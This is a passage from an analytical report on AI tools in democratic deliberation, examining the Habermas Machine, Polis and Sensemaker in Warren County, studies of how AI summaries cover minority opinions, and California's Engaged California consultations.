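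An agent that raises a member's objection anonymously may still reveal whose it is. If four people in a group of five have already said they support a proposal, everyone can guess that the objection came from the fifth. The agent should therefore ask the dissenter privately before raising the objection. It should also make clear whether an objection comes from a member or is its own. An experiment on such agents should measure whether the group heard the objection, whether the majority answered it, whether anyone changed their mind, and whether the dissenter thought the agent had stated it correctly.

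Stanford's prompts are a more modest way to bring dissent into a discussion. One is a question about what someone who disagrees with the participant would say, and others quote the least-discussed argument. Human experts vet the listed arguments beforehand, and a participant still has to make the case. But the software can only draw attention to arguments on the organiser's list, so it would not bring up the paramedic's point about ambulances unless somebody had thought of it before the session.

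### Who controls the agenda

Participants on Stanford's platform control the pace of the discussion, but the organiser chooses the proposals, the arguments, their order and which arguments appear only if participants click for more details. Participants can't add a proposal to the agenda. Since May 2025, organisers have been able to shuffle the arguments on each side, although the shuffle wasn't fully random until January 2026.

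This matters most when the sponsor has an interest in the answer, as Meta did when its forums discussed rules for virtual reality. Organisers shouldn't present a fair speaking queue as evidence that the list of options was fair. Gelauff and colleagues also see potential in using generative AI to draft agendas for human experts to check. Such a draft could introduce a slant before any participant logs in.

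AI can also influence the discussion through the questions put to the experts. Since April 2025, the platform has been able to combine the rooms' questions into a short list within minutes, and the organiser can let a language model write the combined versions. Suppose participants in several rooms ask whether a carbon tax would raise their heating bills, and the model turns this into "How can the government protect households from the costs of a carbon tax?" The new question assumes that the tax will go ahead, so the experts may never discuss whether it should.

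The audit by De and colleagues might not detect this, because a question can cover the right subject and still favour one side. To measure the slant, researchers could show the original questions and the model's version to people on both sides of the issue, without saying which is which, and ask whether each question favours an answer.

Organisers can avoid the problem by choosing from the questions participants wrote, which also did better than the model's questions in the audit. If they use a model to combine questions, they should show the experts the originals next to the combined version and give the groups that submitted them a minute to object.

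## The Habermas Machine: how it works and how it measures up

People using the Habermas Machine each write to it, and it writes a group statement on their behalf. They never speak to each other, whereas Stanford's platform organises a conversation. Google DeepMind developed the machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) reports the results of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

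### From five opinions to one statement

A session starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, and a group of up to five people. *habermas machine*, an online guide to the article and its supplement, describes the steps:

1. Each person privately rates their agreement with a position on the question and writes three to ten sentences explaining their opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
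3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats this to produce four statements, which the participants rank themselves.
6. Participants write critiques of the statement that came top.
7. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those.
8. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one, and rate their agreement with the position again.

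The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question, according to a 2026 paper in which the machine's designers, Tessler and colleagues, describe what it can and can't yet do.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that was already dated when the article came out. The developers trained the writing model in three rounds, using statements that participants had rated above 5 out of 7 on average. They trained the predicting model on participants' real rankings. It reads one person's opinion and one statement, and gives the statement a score. If statements A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the estimated probability that the person prefers A is

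*eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*)

If two options score 2 and 1, the model gives about a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

The machine combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting. A statement wins if it would beat each of the others in a direct vote. If the preferences form a loop, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest win. The designers chose it partly because adding near-copies of a statement doesn't change the result. In the example of the three drafts, a near-copy could change the outcome of the proportional veto.

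### Votes that nobody cast

The election in step 4 is simulated. As Revel and Pénigaud point out, the machine infers people's preferences from what they wrote instead of asking them. When the designers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements people endorsed, so the quality of the predictions matters a great deal.

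Revel and Pénigaud report that Remesh, another platform that infers missing votes, gets 75 to 80% of them right. The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that a machine with that accuracy, choosing between two drafts for a group of five, picks the one most of the group prefers. The estimate assumes that the machine's errors are independent.

| How the group really divides | 75% of predictions correct | 80% of predictions correct |
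|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 90% | 94% |
| 4–1 | 79% | 85% |
| 3–2 | 62% | 65% |

The simulated election is least reliable when the group is divided, which is when people most need a mediator. The real vote in step 5 offers some protection by letting participants rank a bad draft last, but they can't recover a good draft that the machine discarded.

Errors could also affect some people more than others. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write standard English. This would be like giving some voters a confusing ballot in an ordinary election. They suggest showing participants the predictions made about them, so that they can correct mistakes. Organisers should do this, because the predictions serve as votes and participants could not otherwise check them.

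In the designers' tests, the small model trained to predict people's rankings did so more accurately than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old, so today's models may perform differently. But anyone who builds a similar mediator from an ordinary chatbot should test its predictions against real rankings before using it.

### Caucus mediation

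The Habermas Machine uses caucus mediation, in which each participant deals privately with the mediator and not with the others. A human mediator might do the same by carrying offers between two neighbours who can't be in a room together.

This has some clear advantages for political discussion. Nobody can interrupt or talk over anyone else, and a shy member's paragraph reaches the mediator just as a barrister's does. Tessler and colleagues argue that people may also be more honest because they don't have to worry about how the others will see them. In their surveys, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

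The drawback is that members learn each other's reasons only through the mediator. At a table, members can question a weak argument or change their minds when they hear a strong one. In a caucus, they hear only the arguments that the mediator includes in the group statement. Members can use the critique round to object that the machine left out their own point, but they can't object to the omission of someone else's point if they never knew about it.

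Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design rules out deliberation from the start. Participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and they never have to defend an opinion to anyone who disagrees. The designers partly agree. At a public talk reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and said that digital mediation loses emotional cues and personal bonds.

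They disagree more about how much the loss matters. Tessler and colleagues reply that a decision may affect far more people than could ever meet in person, so the benefits of meeting have to be weighed against the exclusion of everyone else. That is a fair argument for using the machine with thousands of people, but a poor one for using it with the 99 members of a citizens' assembly, who are already in the same building.

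### The comparison with human mediators

The best-known result comes from an experiment with 75 groups, in which a human mediator and the machine each wrote a statement based on the same opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

According to the online guide, the human mediators came from the same pool of people as the participants. They were amateurs, not the professional facilitators an assembly would hire. They also had no critique round, so the experiment compared first drafts and can't show whether they or the machine would have made better use of objections.

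People in the groups rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than the human-written ones. But outside raters saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The machine's advantage may therefore have been mostly in the writing. A language model produces a tidy paragraph more reliably than a member of the public with a few minutes to write, and readers may assume that a tidy statement is a fair one.

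The result still matters. A local council that wants residents' views on a minor question often can't afford a professional, so its alternative to the machine may be an amateur or nobody. But the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim, common in accounts of the machine, that AI mediates better than people do.

### Did people really come closer together?

After sessions with the machine, agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions didn't converge among people who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator.

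That comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that people converge as soon as they find out what others think. But it doesn't show that the mediator has to be a machine, since the human mediators raised agreement by about as much without a critique round, according to the online guide. A text that draws the group's opinions together seems to raise agreement, whoever writes it.

The rise in agreement is also less likely to reflect false consensus than endorsement of the group statement would be. Participants rated their position in private and on a specific claim, such as "Voting should be compulsory", which leaves little room for two people to agree while meaning opposite things. But they gave these ratings at the end of the same session, so the figures don't show whether the change lasted.

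Tessler was asked at the talk about deeply polarised topics such as Brexit, and said that the shifts in opinion were small but significant and that views on entrenched issues were largely unaffected. I find that more reassuring than disappointing, because it would be alarming if fifteen minutes with a text generator could reverse people's views on Brexit.

### Whether the group statement means what it seems to mean

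The evidence on the statements is harder to interpret. In 66.6% of rounds, participants called the group statement the best expression of their view, and in 60.3% they said their view hadn't changed. If both figures cover the same rounds, participants gave both answers in at least 26.9% of them (66.6 + 60.3 − 100).

One innocent explanation is that most people don't often write about topics like the voting age, so a well-drafted paragraph may express what somebody already thought better than their own attempt did. If so, the machine found agreement that already existed, which is what a good mediator should do.

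The less favorable explanation is that the statement was vague enough for people on both sides to find their own views in it. A supporter and an opponent could each have kept their view and still called the statement the best expression of it. Some participants may also have dropped an objection without considering that a change of view. The two percentages are consistent with all of these explanations. Asking participants what the statement ruled out would have helped to distinguish between them.

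A later analysis of the same data gives some evidence on vagueness. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measured how ambiguous the machine's statements were by checking whether readers would apply them in the same way. Take the sentence "Immigration should be fair and controlled" and a specific case, such as a government that doubles the number of work visas. Raters judge whether the sentence permits it. If a share *p* of them say yes, the disagreement on that case is

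4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 if all the raters give the same answer, 0.36 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The ambiguity of a statement is the average over many cases. (In the full method each rater also says whether the text prohibits the case, and the two answers are averaged.)

Dong and colleagues scored about 70 statements on each of eight questions, and kept only groups that included at least one supporter and one opponent. The more ambiguous a statement was, the fewer people strongly agreed with it, and the more people agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Vague statements therefore didn't win over opponents, and they seem to have weakened supporters' agreement.

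This counts against the argument that training on endorsement must push a mediator towards empty text. That argument depends on people objecting less to vagueness than to a commitment they dislike. If vague statements lose strong support and gain none from opponents, training on approval should favour specific statements at least somewhat.

I wouldn't put too much weight on it yet. Language models played the raters and invented the cases. In a check on 20 university speech policies, the models' scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores, and nobody ran such a check on the Habermas Machine's statements. The pattern could also arise without vagueness putting anyone off, because a badly divided group may get a vaguer statement and also be less enthusiastic about any statement. Bakker, who helped design the machine, is also one of the study's four authors, although the finding went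 against their initial hypothesis.

The machine also has to produce a statement even when a group has nothing to agree on. Palomo Hernández objects that a session can't end with the finding that positions are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give a later meeting its agenda. Revel and Pénigaud also note that developers could instruct the machine to look for disagreement.

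Both are right that the technology allows it. But the published system learned from statements people rated highly, and people may not rate an accurate account of a dispute highly. Developers who want such accounts would have to reward them in training, for example by asking participants whether the text describes the dispute correctly as well as whether they agree with it.

### How much weight the minority got

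The designers tested whether the statements favoured the majority by turning opinions and statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared the embedding of a claim, such as that voting should be compulsory, with the embedding of its opposite to find the direction that separates the two positions. Group statements usually fell between the opinions that went into them.

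The designers then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement. A weight of 0 would mean, roughly, that the statement followed only the majority, and a weight of 1 that it followed only the minority. The minority's average weight was 0.29 in the first statements, which matched its share of the participants, and rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

The increase probably occurs because people who dislike the first statement have more to say about it, so their complaints supply more of the new material. Whether this is fair depends on what the statement is for. Giving dissenters extra space may be sensible in a text that everyone is supposed to be able to accept. But it would mislead a minister reading a report on what the public thinks, unless the report also gave the number of dissenters.

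An average weight of 0.29 can also hide very unequal treatment. The average would be the same if the machine gave the minority no weight in half the groups and a weight of 0.58 in the other half. Chooi and colleagues made this objection to the machine's voting rule, and it also applies to the measurement.

A more basic limit is that the weight measures a statement's position, not its reasons. A statement that backed closing the high street for cleaner air could score just as well without the paramedic's point about ambulances. We can't tell from the experiments how often an unusual reason survived.

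While the text moved towards the minority, people's opinions more often moved towards the majority. This might be because the majority had better arguments, or because dissenters could tell from the statement that they were outnumbered, even though it was written through private exchanges. Caucus mediation protects people from disapproving looks, but a lone supporter of compulsory voting who reads "We believe that voting should remain voluntary" still learns where the rest of the group stands. A version of the experiment that hid the balance of opinion from some groups could separate persuasion from conformity.

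### Tests for slant

The designers also checked whether readers moved towards one side when a statement leaned further that way than the group's opinions justified. They found no statistical relationship.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the test is weaker than it sounds. Spada and Vreeland assigned their partial moderators at random, but nobody assigned the slant at random here, so other differences between groups could have masked an effect. The machine was also designed to write statements that everyone would accept, and most of the slants were probably small, so the test can't show what a large slant would do. People who wrote with a deliberately biased autocomplete tool did shift their attitudes, even when the researchers had warned them.

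The test also doesn't show that the statements were free of slant, because it is about how slant affects readers. Participants saw the machine's statements as less biased than the human mediators', but readers are bad at detecting subtle steering.

The designers repeated their experiment with about 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and on certain topics separate groups moved in the same direction. Because the same model wrote for every group, a bias in the model could have caused this. If each group had had its own human mediator, the shared movement would be good evidence that one side had stronger arguments.

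Researchers could test whether a slant in the machine's statements shifts opinions by giving half the groups statements from a version with a known, mild slant, and comparing how far opinions move in each half. They would need participants' consent and would have to explain the slant afterwards. They could also have several models mediate the same question. If groups moved the same way whichever model wrote the statements, a bias specific to one model would be an unlikely explanation, though models can share a bias.

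### Who chose the questions

The designers chose the questions without participants' involvement. They wrote a set of examples, used a language model to generate more from them, and then removed those they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments.

Palomo Hernández regards it as a serious fault, because members of a democratic body should control what they discuss. He says the examples included whether horoscopes are good for people to read but nothing on regulating big technology companies, a subject in which Google has an interest. Another example was whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which suggests that they have already gone up.

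Researchers normally choose the questions in an experiment, and Palomo Hernández accepts that a group could use the machine on its own questions. But the filtering removed the topics on which people are most likely to insult each other, so the experiments show little about how the machine handles a demand that some participants would find degrading. An assembly on asylum or policing can't filter its subject in that way.

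The article calls the exercise with the representative sample a virtual citizens' assembly, but the members heard no experts, questioned no witnesses and didn't talk to each other. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs selection by lot, helped to recruit them. Ireland's assembly members, by comparison, spent six weekends on a single subject. The exercise shows that the machine's results hold for a sample that resembles the population. It doesn't show whether the machine would help people who have spent weeks studying a question, who may be less willing to accept a general statement.

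### Ideas that came from the machine

In the session on compulsory voting reproduced in the online guide, the machine proposed that the government should invest in non-compulsory ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. The group voted for the machine's statement, and four of the five participants ended up against fining people who don't vote.

A human mediator might well have proposed the same turnout policy, and the participants were free to criticise it. But the machine writes in the group's voice. A statement that begins "We believe" doesn't show which ideas came from the members, so even a participant could easily assume that another member had thought of the policy.

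Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They say that a mediator might propose plans "perhaps even provocatively", as long as people remain free to reject them, and that its statements are proposals for further discussion, not binding policies. But members can treat a suggestion like an expert's only if they know where it came from and can discuss it. Software could mark the machine's own ideas by linking each sentence to the opinions behind it and flagging any sentence without a source. Discussing those ideas requires conversation, which caucus mediation leaves out.

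### From five people to a thousand

The designers write that the machine's main promise is in helping people deliberate quickly, fairly and in large numbers, more than in beating human mediators. But their experiments used groups of up to five, a size at which they acknowledge a human can compete.

They concede that simply adding people could fail. If the machine is used to find a statement that a thousand participants will endorse, it may produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", even though its statements for small groups were informative. It would also be hard to check whether a statement combining a thousand opinions rests partly on opinions nobody expressed.

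Their preferred remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could read the statements at every stage, so they could see what had happened to their own views.

This would be easier to check than one enormous summary, but views could be lost at each of the three stages. If four of the ten people at every table oppose a plan and each table's statement follows the other six, the objections of 400 people disappear at the first stage, and the later stages receive only statements that look unanimous. The designers measured proportional weight in small groups, but nobody has shown that it would survive all three stages.

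Real stakes would also give participants a reason to exaggerate. The machine treats what they write as what they think, and Tessler and colleagues accept that some may learn to manipulate it. Ranked voting normally limits the value of exaggeration, but the machine predicts each person's rankings from a paragraph they wrote. Someone who could accept a compromise might write as if they never would, so that the model predicts they'd rank every compromise last. The participants' own votes would correct this only if a better draft were still among the options.

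### What has happened since

By late 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the main experiment with new participants, or an account of a public body using the machine to reach a decision. The designers released their questions and data, which led to Dong and colleagues' analysis. Other teams have built on the idea. The Habermolt website has AI delegates write the opinions too because, as Low and colleagues explain, the original machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back.

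The closest thing to a test of the Habermas Machine under real political pressure used a different process. Between April and July 2024, a team that included Bakker and two others who worked on the ambiguity study combined language models with online dialogues to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. People who already work for peace are an unusual group, so their agreement can't show how the Habermas Machine would do with residents who disagree about a bypass.

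Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the result, and whether they could keep trusting the machine during a political fight. They also suggest a more cautious use, in which a human facilitator edits the machine's draft before showing it to the group. An assembly could try this without handing over any decision. Half the tables would work from an edited machine draft and half from one written by their facilitator, and every member would then say in private what the text commits them to.

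## AI summaries of thousands of contributions

In a consultation with thousands of contributions, almost nobody reads them all, so most people learn what the others said from a summary. They are unlikely to notice when it distorts an opinion, as they could if there were only five to read. Whoever writes the summary, whether a person or an AI, can therefore change the apparent result without changing any votes.

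### Theme teams

AmericaSpeaks, a non-profit that closed in 2014, ran town meetings for thousands of people in a single hall. In July 2002 it brought more than 4,000 to a convention centre in New York to discuss plans for the World Trade Center site. Participants sat at tables of about ten, each with a facilitator, and someone at each table typed its ideas into a networked laptop. A "theme team" read the notes as they arrived and condensed them into a short list, which the organisers projected on large screens. Participants then voted with keypads.

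A theme team has to work very fast. If 400 tables send three ideas each and 12 people divide them up to read in half an hour, each person has 100 ideas and 18 seconds per idea. That is enough time to notice what many tables repeat but not to understand an unfamiliar argument. People whose idea never reaches the screen also can't tell whether the team rejected it, merged it with something else or never read it, a complaint that applies equally to AI. Participants at least see the team's list the same day and can object, while people who send comments to a website may wait months for the report.

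### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, an open-source website that governments have used since the 2010s, reduces the need for a theme team by having people vote on each other's short statements. Anyone can submit one, and others click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". There is no reply button, which prevents quarrels but also stops people from asking what a statement means.

The software then sorts voters into groups by how similarly they voted, without needing to know their age or party. For each statement, it estimates the level of agreement in a group as

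(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

and multiplies the groups' figures together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting too much. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and that person agreed, the group's figure is 2/3 instead of 1.

Suppose the software finds a group of 900 people and a group of 100, and everyone votes on three statements about a town centre.

| Statement | Support among the 900 | Support among the 100 | Support overall | Score |
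|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the high street to cars | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.195 |
| Close it on Sundays only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Add disabled parking on the high street | 5% | 95% | 14% | 0.05 |

Full closure has the most support overall, but Sunday closure has the highest score because the score multiplies the two groups' levels of support, so low support in either group reduces it. This scoring method prevents an organiser from presenting the majority's favourite as common ground when most of the smaller group opposes it.

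The score doesn't help the smaller group get its own demands heard, though. Disabled parking is what the 100 want most, but it scores lowest, so an organiser who publishes only the top of the ranking will leave it out. Statements too bland to oppose also score highly. "The town centre should be safe", backed by 99% of both groups, would score 0.97. Scores from different conversations aren't comparable, because the product shrinks as the number of groups grows. A statement with 70% support in each of five large groups would score only about 0.17.

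### Bowling Green, Kentucky

A ranked list of thousands of statements is still too long to read. A language model can sort the statements into topics, name the topics and write a paragraph about each, but it can lose or alter a view at any of these steps.

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, used Polis to ask residents what the area should be like in 2050. It then sorted and summarised the answers with Sensemaker, a tool Jigsaw built on Google's Gemini model. A local strategy firm ran the project. According to Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025), 7,890 residents weighed in 1,034,868 times over 33 days. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas and calls the exercise the largest town hall in American history.

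Turnout was high for local government. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, told PBS that an ordinary town hall might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy (Woodruff and Carlson, *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, 2025). In the same report, a mother said that people could take part before work or during a lunch break.

Nobody can say how well the participants represented the county, because they chose to take part and the organisers stored no demographic data to compare with the population. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes the turnout as equivalent to one in ten residents of Bowling Green. But the consultation covered the whole county, which has about 150,000 residents, so the share of the county that took part was closer to one in twenty.

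The million votes were also thinly spread. The average participant voted on 131 of the 3,940 ideas, or about 3%, and the average idea received 263 votes. If a tenth of the voters formed a distinct group, only about 26 of them would have voted on a typical idea, and a true agreement rate of 50% could easily appear as 31% or 69%. The data therefore show the views of residents as a whole much better than those of a small group.

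#### What 80% agreement meant

The most widely reported finding was that 80% of voters agreed on over half the proposals. Gorman took this as evidence against the idea that the country is split in two, and pointed out that people voted without knowing who had written each proposal. This anonymity is an advantage of Polis, since people can't reject a good proposal because of its author's party.

However, over half the proposals is about 2,000 ideas, far more than any county could carry out. Voters could agree to one idea without giving up another. Suppose 80% of voters want lower local taxes and 80% want a new bus network. At least 60% (80 + 80 − 100) must want both, and the figures don't show which they would give up. Woodruff and Carlson acknowledge that some of the residents' priorities conflict. A citizens' assembly would have had to settle such conflicts. The 80% figure describes agreement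 on a list of wishes, so it doesn't show that residents would agree on a budget.

#### What Sensemaker wrote

Sensemaker's paragraphs mostly list subjects. One sentence on transport ends with "parking solutions were also discussed". That phrase covers 47 separate ideas, but a reader can't tell from it whether residents wanted more parking or less.

How the ideas were sorted also affected the impression the report gives. The report puts 59 ideas about homelessness and social services under "Public Safety & Services" and 21 about homelessness under "Housing". Both choices are defensible, but a housing official who read only the housing chapter would miss most of the subject. Someone who wanted shelters might also dislike seeing them grouped with crime and policing.

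Innovation Engine sensibly marked the AI-written summaries with an asterisk, told readers to verify conclusions before using them to make decisions, and made the full data set public. Because the data were public, Boehmer and colleagues could use the comments in their research on proportional sets of statements, although they tested their own method and not the county's report. Google Cloud reports that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan, but that figure measures their confidence in the report, not its accuracy.

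Volunteers, not AI, turned the results into proposals. Working in eight groups, they reviewed the public's ideas and combined them with their own, and the county received nine priority initiatives in April 2026. The first initiative in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) is to tell a consistent story about the area, and the second is to attract new kinds of talent. Residents had submitted 237 ideas on community pride and image, more than the 209 on roads and traffic, so the first initiative has some basis in what they wrote. But the number of ideas on a topic doesn't show how many people support them, and the volunteers added ideas of their own, so readers shouldn't treat the nine initiatives as the outcome of a million votes.

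To address self-selection, the organisers of a national follow-up recruited around 2,500 Americans across every congressional district and balanced the sample by age, race, party, education and other factors, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*.

### How well summaries cover minority opinions

Bowling Green's report can't show how often an AI summariser leaves people out, because nobody asked residents whether it covered their views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured this with a data set, DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

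Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion on the question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small program to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They did this because ordinary language models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's. The trained program's correlation was about 0.48, which is still far from perfect.

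The researchers used this program to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' overall averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving, so a model that can accept a thousand comments may not make good use of them all.

For two of the questions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions each and looked at minority views. They defined a minority in two ways:

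- In the first definition, people identified themselves by answering yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.
- In the second, software compared embeddings of the opinions, as the Habermas Machine's designers did, and picked out the opinions least like their neighbours. On tariffs, it searched separately among people who expected good effects, bad effects or neither, so it could find an unusual reason for a common position. On the open question of how AI had changed people's lives, it searched within topics.

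The table shows how much lower the summaries scored for minority opinions than for other opinions. As a check, the researchers compared randomly chosen opinions with the others.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Tariffs | How AI has changed people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified minority | Up to 0.08 lower | About 0.02 lower |
| Unusual text | 0.03 lower | 0.04 lower |
| Random selection | Differed by 0.001 to 0.002 | Differed by 0.001 to 0.002 |

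The largest gap, 0.08, is bigger than it looks, because the researchers converted the ratings so that one point on the human raters' five-point scale equals 0.125. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two-thirds of a point, and a gap of 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. When the researchers applied the second definition to all ten questions, every model covered unusual opinions less well, by an average of 0.036.

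Fewer than 10% of the people who fit at least one of the two definitions of a minority fit both. One person made the very rare argument that tariffs would help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel out of step with the country. Another felt unusual for being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data, although many others had written much the same. An organiser who protects only people who say they feel unrepresented would therefore miss most of the unusual reasons, including one like the paramedic's.

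#### How far to trust the gap

The random selection rules out the difference in group size as the cause of the gap. But the scoring program might still give lower scores to opinions unlike those in its training data, even when the summary covers them well. Asking the people who wrote the 2,000 opinions to rate the summaries would show whether it does.

Some gap between how well the minority and the majority feel represented is also reasonable. If 30 people out of 1,000 hold a view, a summary in proportion to support will give it one sentence and the majority's view several paragraphs, so the 30 will probably feel less well represented. It matters more whether the summary includes their reason for holding the view, which an average score can't show.

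The study also included no summaries written by people, and a theme team with 18 seconds per idea might well do worse than any of the 18 models. Newer models may do better, although the gap appeared in all 18, including the strong ones.

Slant is harder to judge from these data. The models scored almost the same for neutrality, within about 0.02 of each other. But the people whose ratings trained the program read only the summaries, not the opinions being summarized. They could notice loaded language, but they could not tell whether a summary made one side look more popular or more reasonable than it was.

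The study tested whether models favour the comments they read first and found no meaningful effect, although its introduction lists "order bias" among the problems it identified. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and coverage neither rose nor fell steadily with a comment's place in the list.

### Engaged California

California's state government has run three online consultations since February 2025 under the name Engaged California, and used AI for part of the analysis each time. Most of the evidence about them comes from the state's own accounts.

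#### Recovery from the Los Angeles fires

The first consultation asked people affected by the January 2025 wildfires what the recovery should involve. The state invited more than 3,000 residents who had opted in. They submitted 1,289 comments in the first phase, and a group of policy, disaster-relief and community leaders used generative AI to turn these into 19 policy options. Participants then discussed and voted on the options.

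Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* describes "a community united" around five priorities, from burying power lines (92% average support) to dedicated teams for faster building permits (82%). The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* calls the result "community-wide agreement" because people from the two main fire zones had the same top priorities.

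Participants cast 3,977 votes on 19 options, or about 209 per option. The votes are a useful sign of what engaged survivors wanted, but 209 volunteers are too few to show that two whole communities agree.

"Average support" is also ambiguous. People voted on a scale from strongly oppose to strongly support. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, an average of 82 could mean that everyone was fairly positive, or that 82% strongly supported the option and 18% strongly opposed it. The headline figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the website also plots every vote as a dot, so a careful reader can look for the opponents.

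The experts and the AI had a great deal of influence over what residents could vote on, because they condensed 1,289 comments into 19 options, an average of about 68 comments per option. One option combined increased housing density with expedited permits. Someone who wanted faster permits but not more apartments could explain that in a comment but couldn't express it with a single vote. This is the bundling problem from the French climate convention, and it arose before voting began.

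The state's account of its response overstates the residents' influence. One of the actions it lists is a March 2025 executive order to speed up the burying of power lines. Residents only began commenting that month, so the order can't have been a response to their vote.

#### Ideas from state employees

The second consultation asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks, 1,469 of them left 2,477 comments. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* frankly describes what went wrong.

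Staff had planned to rank solutions by how often they came up, so they wrote instructions for an AI model to extract the problem and the solution from each comment. But the comments were long and full of context, and the extracted solutions were too different to match. The office gave up on a ranking and sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. That was a good decision, because any ranking would have depended on which comments the model treated as the same idea, and readers would have had no reason to suspect this.

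Researchers categorised a random sample of comments by hand and used them to draw up the initial list of categories. The model then applied the categories to the remaining comments, while engineers compared its labels with the researchers' and looked for themes it used too often. When the model couldn't classify a comment, it sometimes gave it all 65 subthemes. The team rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and labelled the last difficult cases by hand. It also saved every version of the instructions, along with the version of the model it had used.

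A plausible but wrong label is much harder to catch than an obvious error like 65 labels on one comment. The office's account doesn't give the share of the AI's labels that matched the researchers'. Readers would know which counts to trust if the office published that figure for each theme.

#### A consultation about AI

The third consultation, Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), was open to every Californian. It collected answers from 7 May to 2 July 2026, and smaller groups then discussed the subject live. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), organisers would select these groups to reflect the state's workforce, and the goal was to find areas of agreement.

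The state announced its report in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news item based on material from the governor's office, three themes had the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The announcement omits the number of participants and the level of support for each theme.

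None of the three themes is about jobs, which is odd because the questionnaire asked people how AI affected their work. Participants may have cared more about other things and said so, which would be a good sign that they could change the agenda. Or they may have disagreed too much about work for a theme on it to get strong support, in which case the search for agreement would have kept the original subject out of the main themes.

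Officials told *Government Technology* that the raw data is available for independent analysis (*In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, 2026). A researcher may therefore be able to count the comments about jobs and see how the AI summaries represented them.

### Checking a summary

In these consultations, AI summaries exaggerated agreement and blurred minority reasons more than they replaced people's own thinking. Participants wrote the ideas, and in Bowling Green they also voted on the exact words. The risks grew when someone turned those words into themes, options or headlines, so checks are most useful at that step.

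One common safeguard is to link each claim in a summary to the comments behind it. The California employees' data set similarly links themes to individual comments, so a reader can open a theme and see what people wrote. These links help readers spot invented claims, but they don't reveal what a summary leaves out. A summary could have an accurate link for every sentence and still ignore a third of the contributors.

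A reviewer looking for omissions has to start from the comments and check which sentence of the summary covers each one. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary that reduces that concern to "community impact". A reviewer who reads 300 of the comments at random would expect to find about six of the 200 and could then see that the summary had lost their point. But a comment that only one person made has a 3% chance of being in that sample, and its author is the person most likely to notice that the summary left it out.

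That is a strong reason to let participants correct the summary. Weinberg recommends showing people how the system categorised their contribution and letting them flag mistakes, and finds that publicly sponsored consultations still largely fall short on this. The criticism has some credibility because its publisher, the Carnegie Endowment, is a partner in Engaged California.

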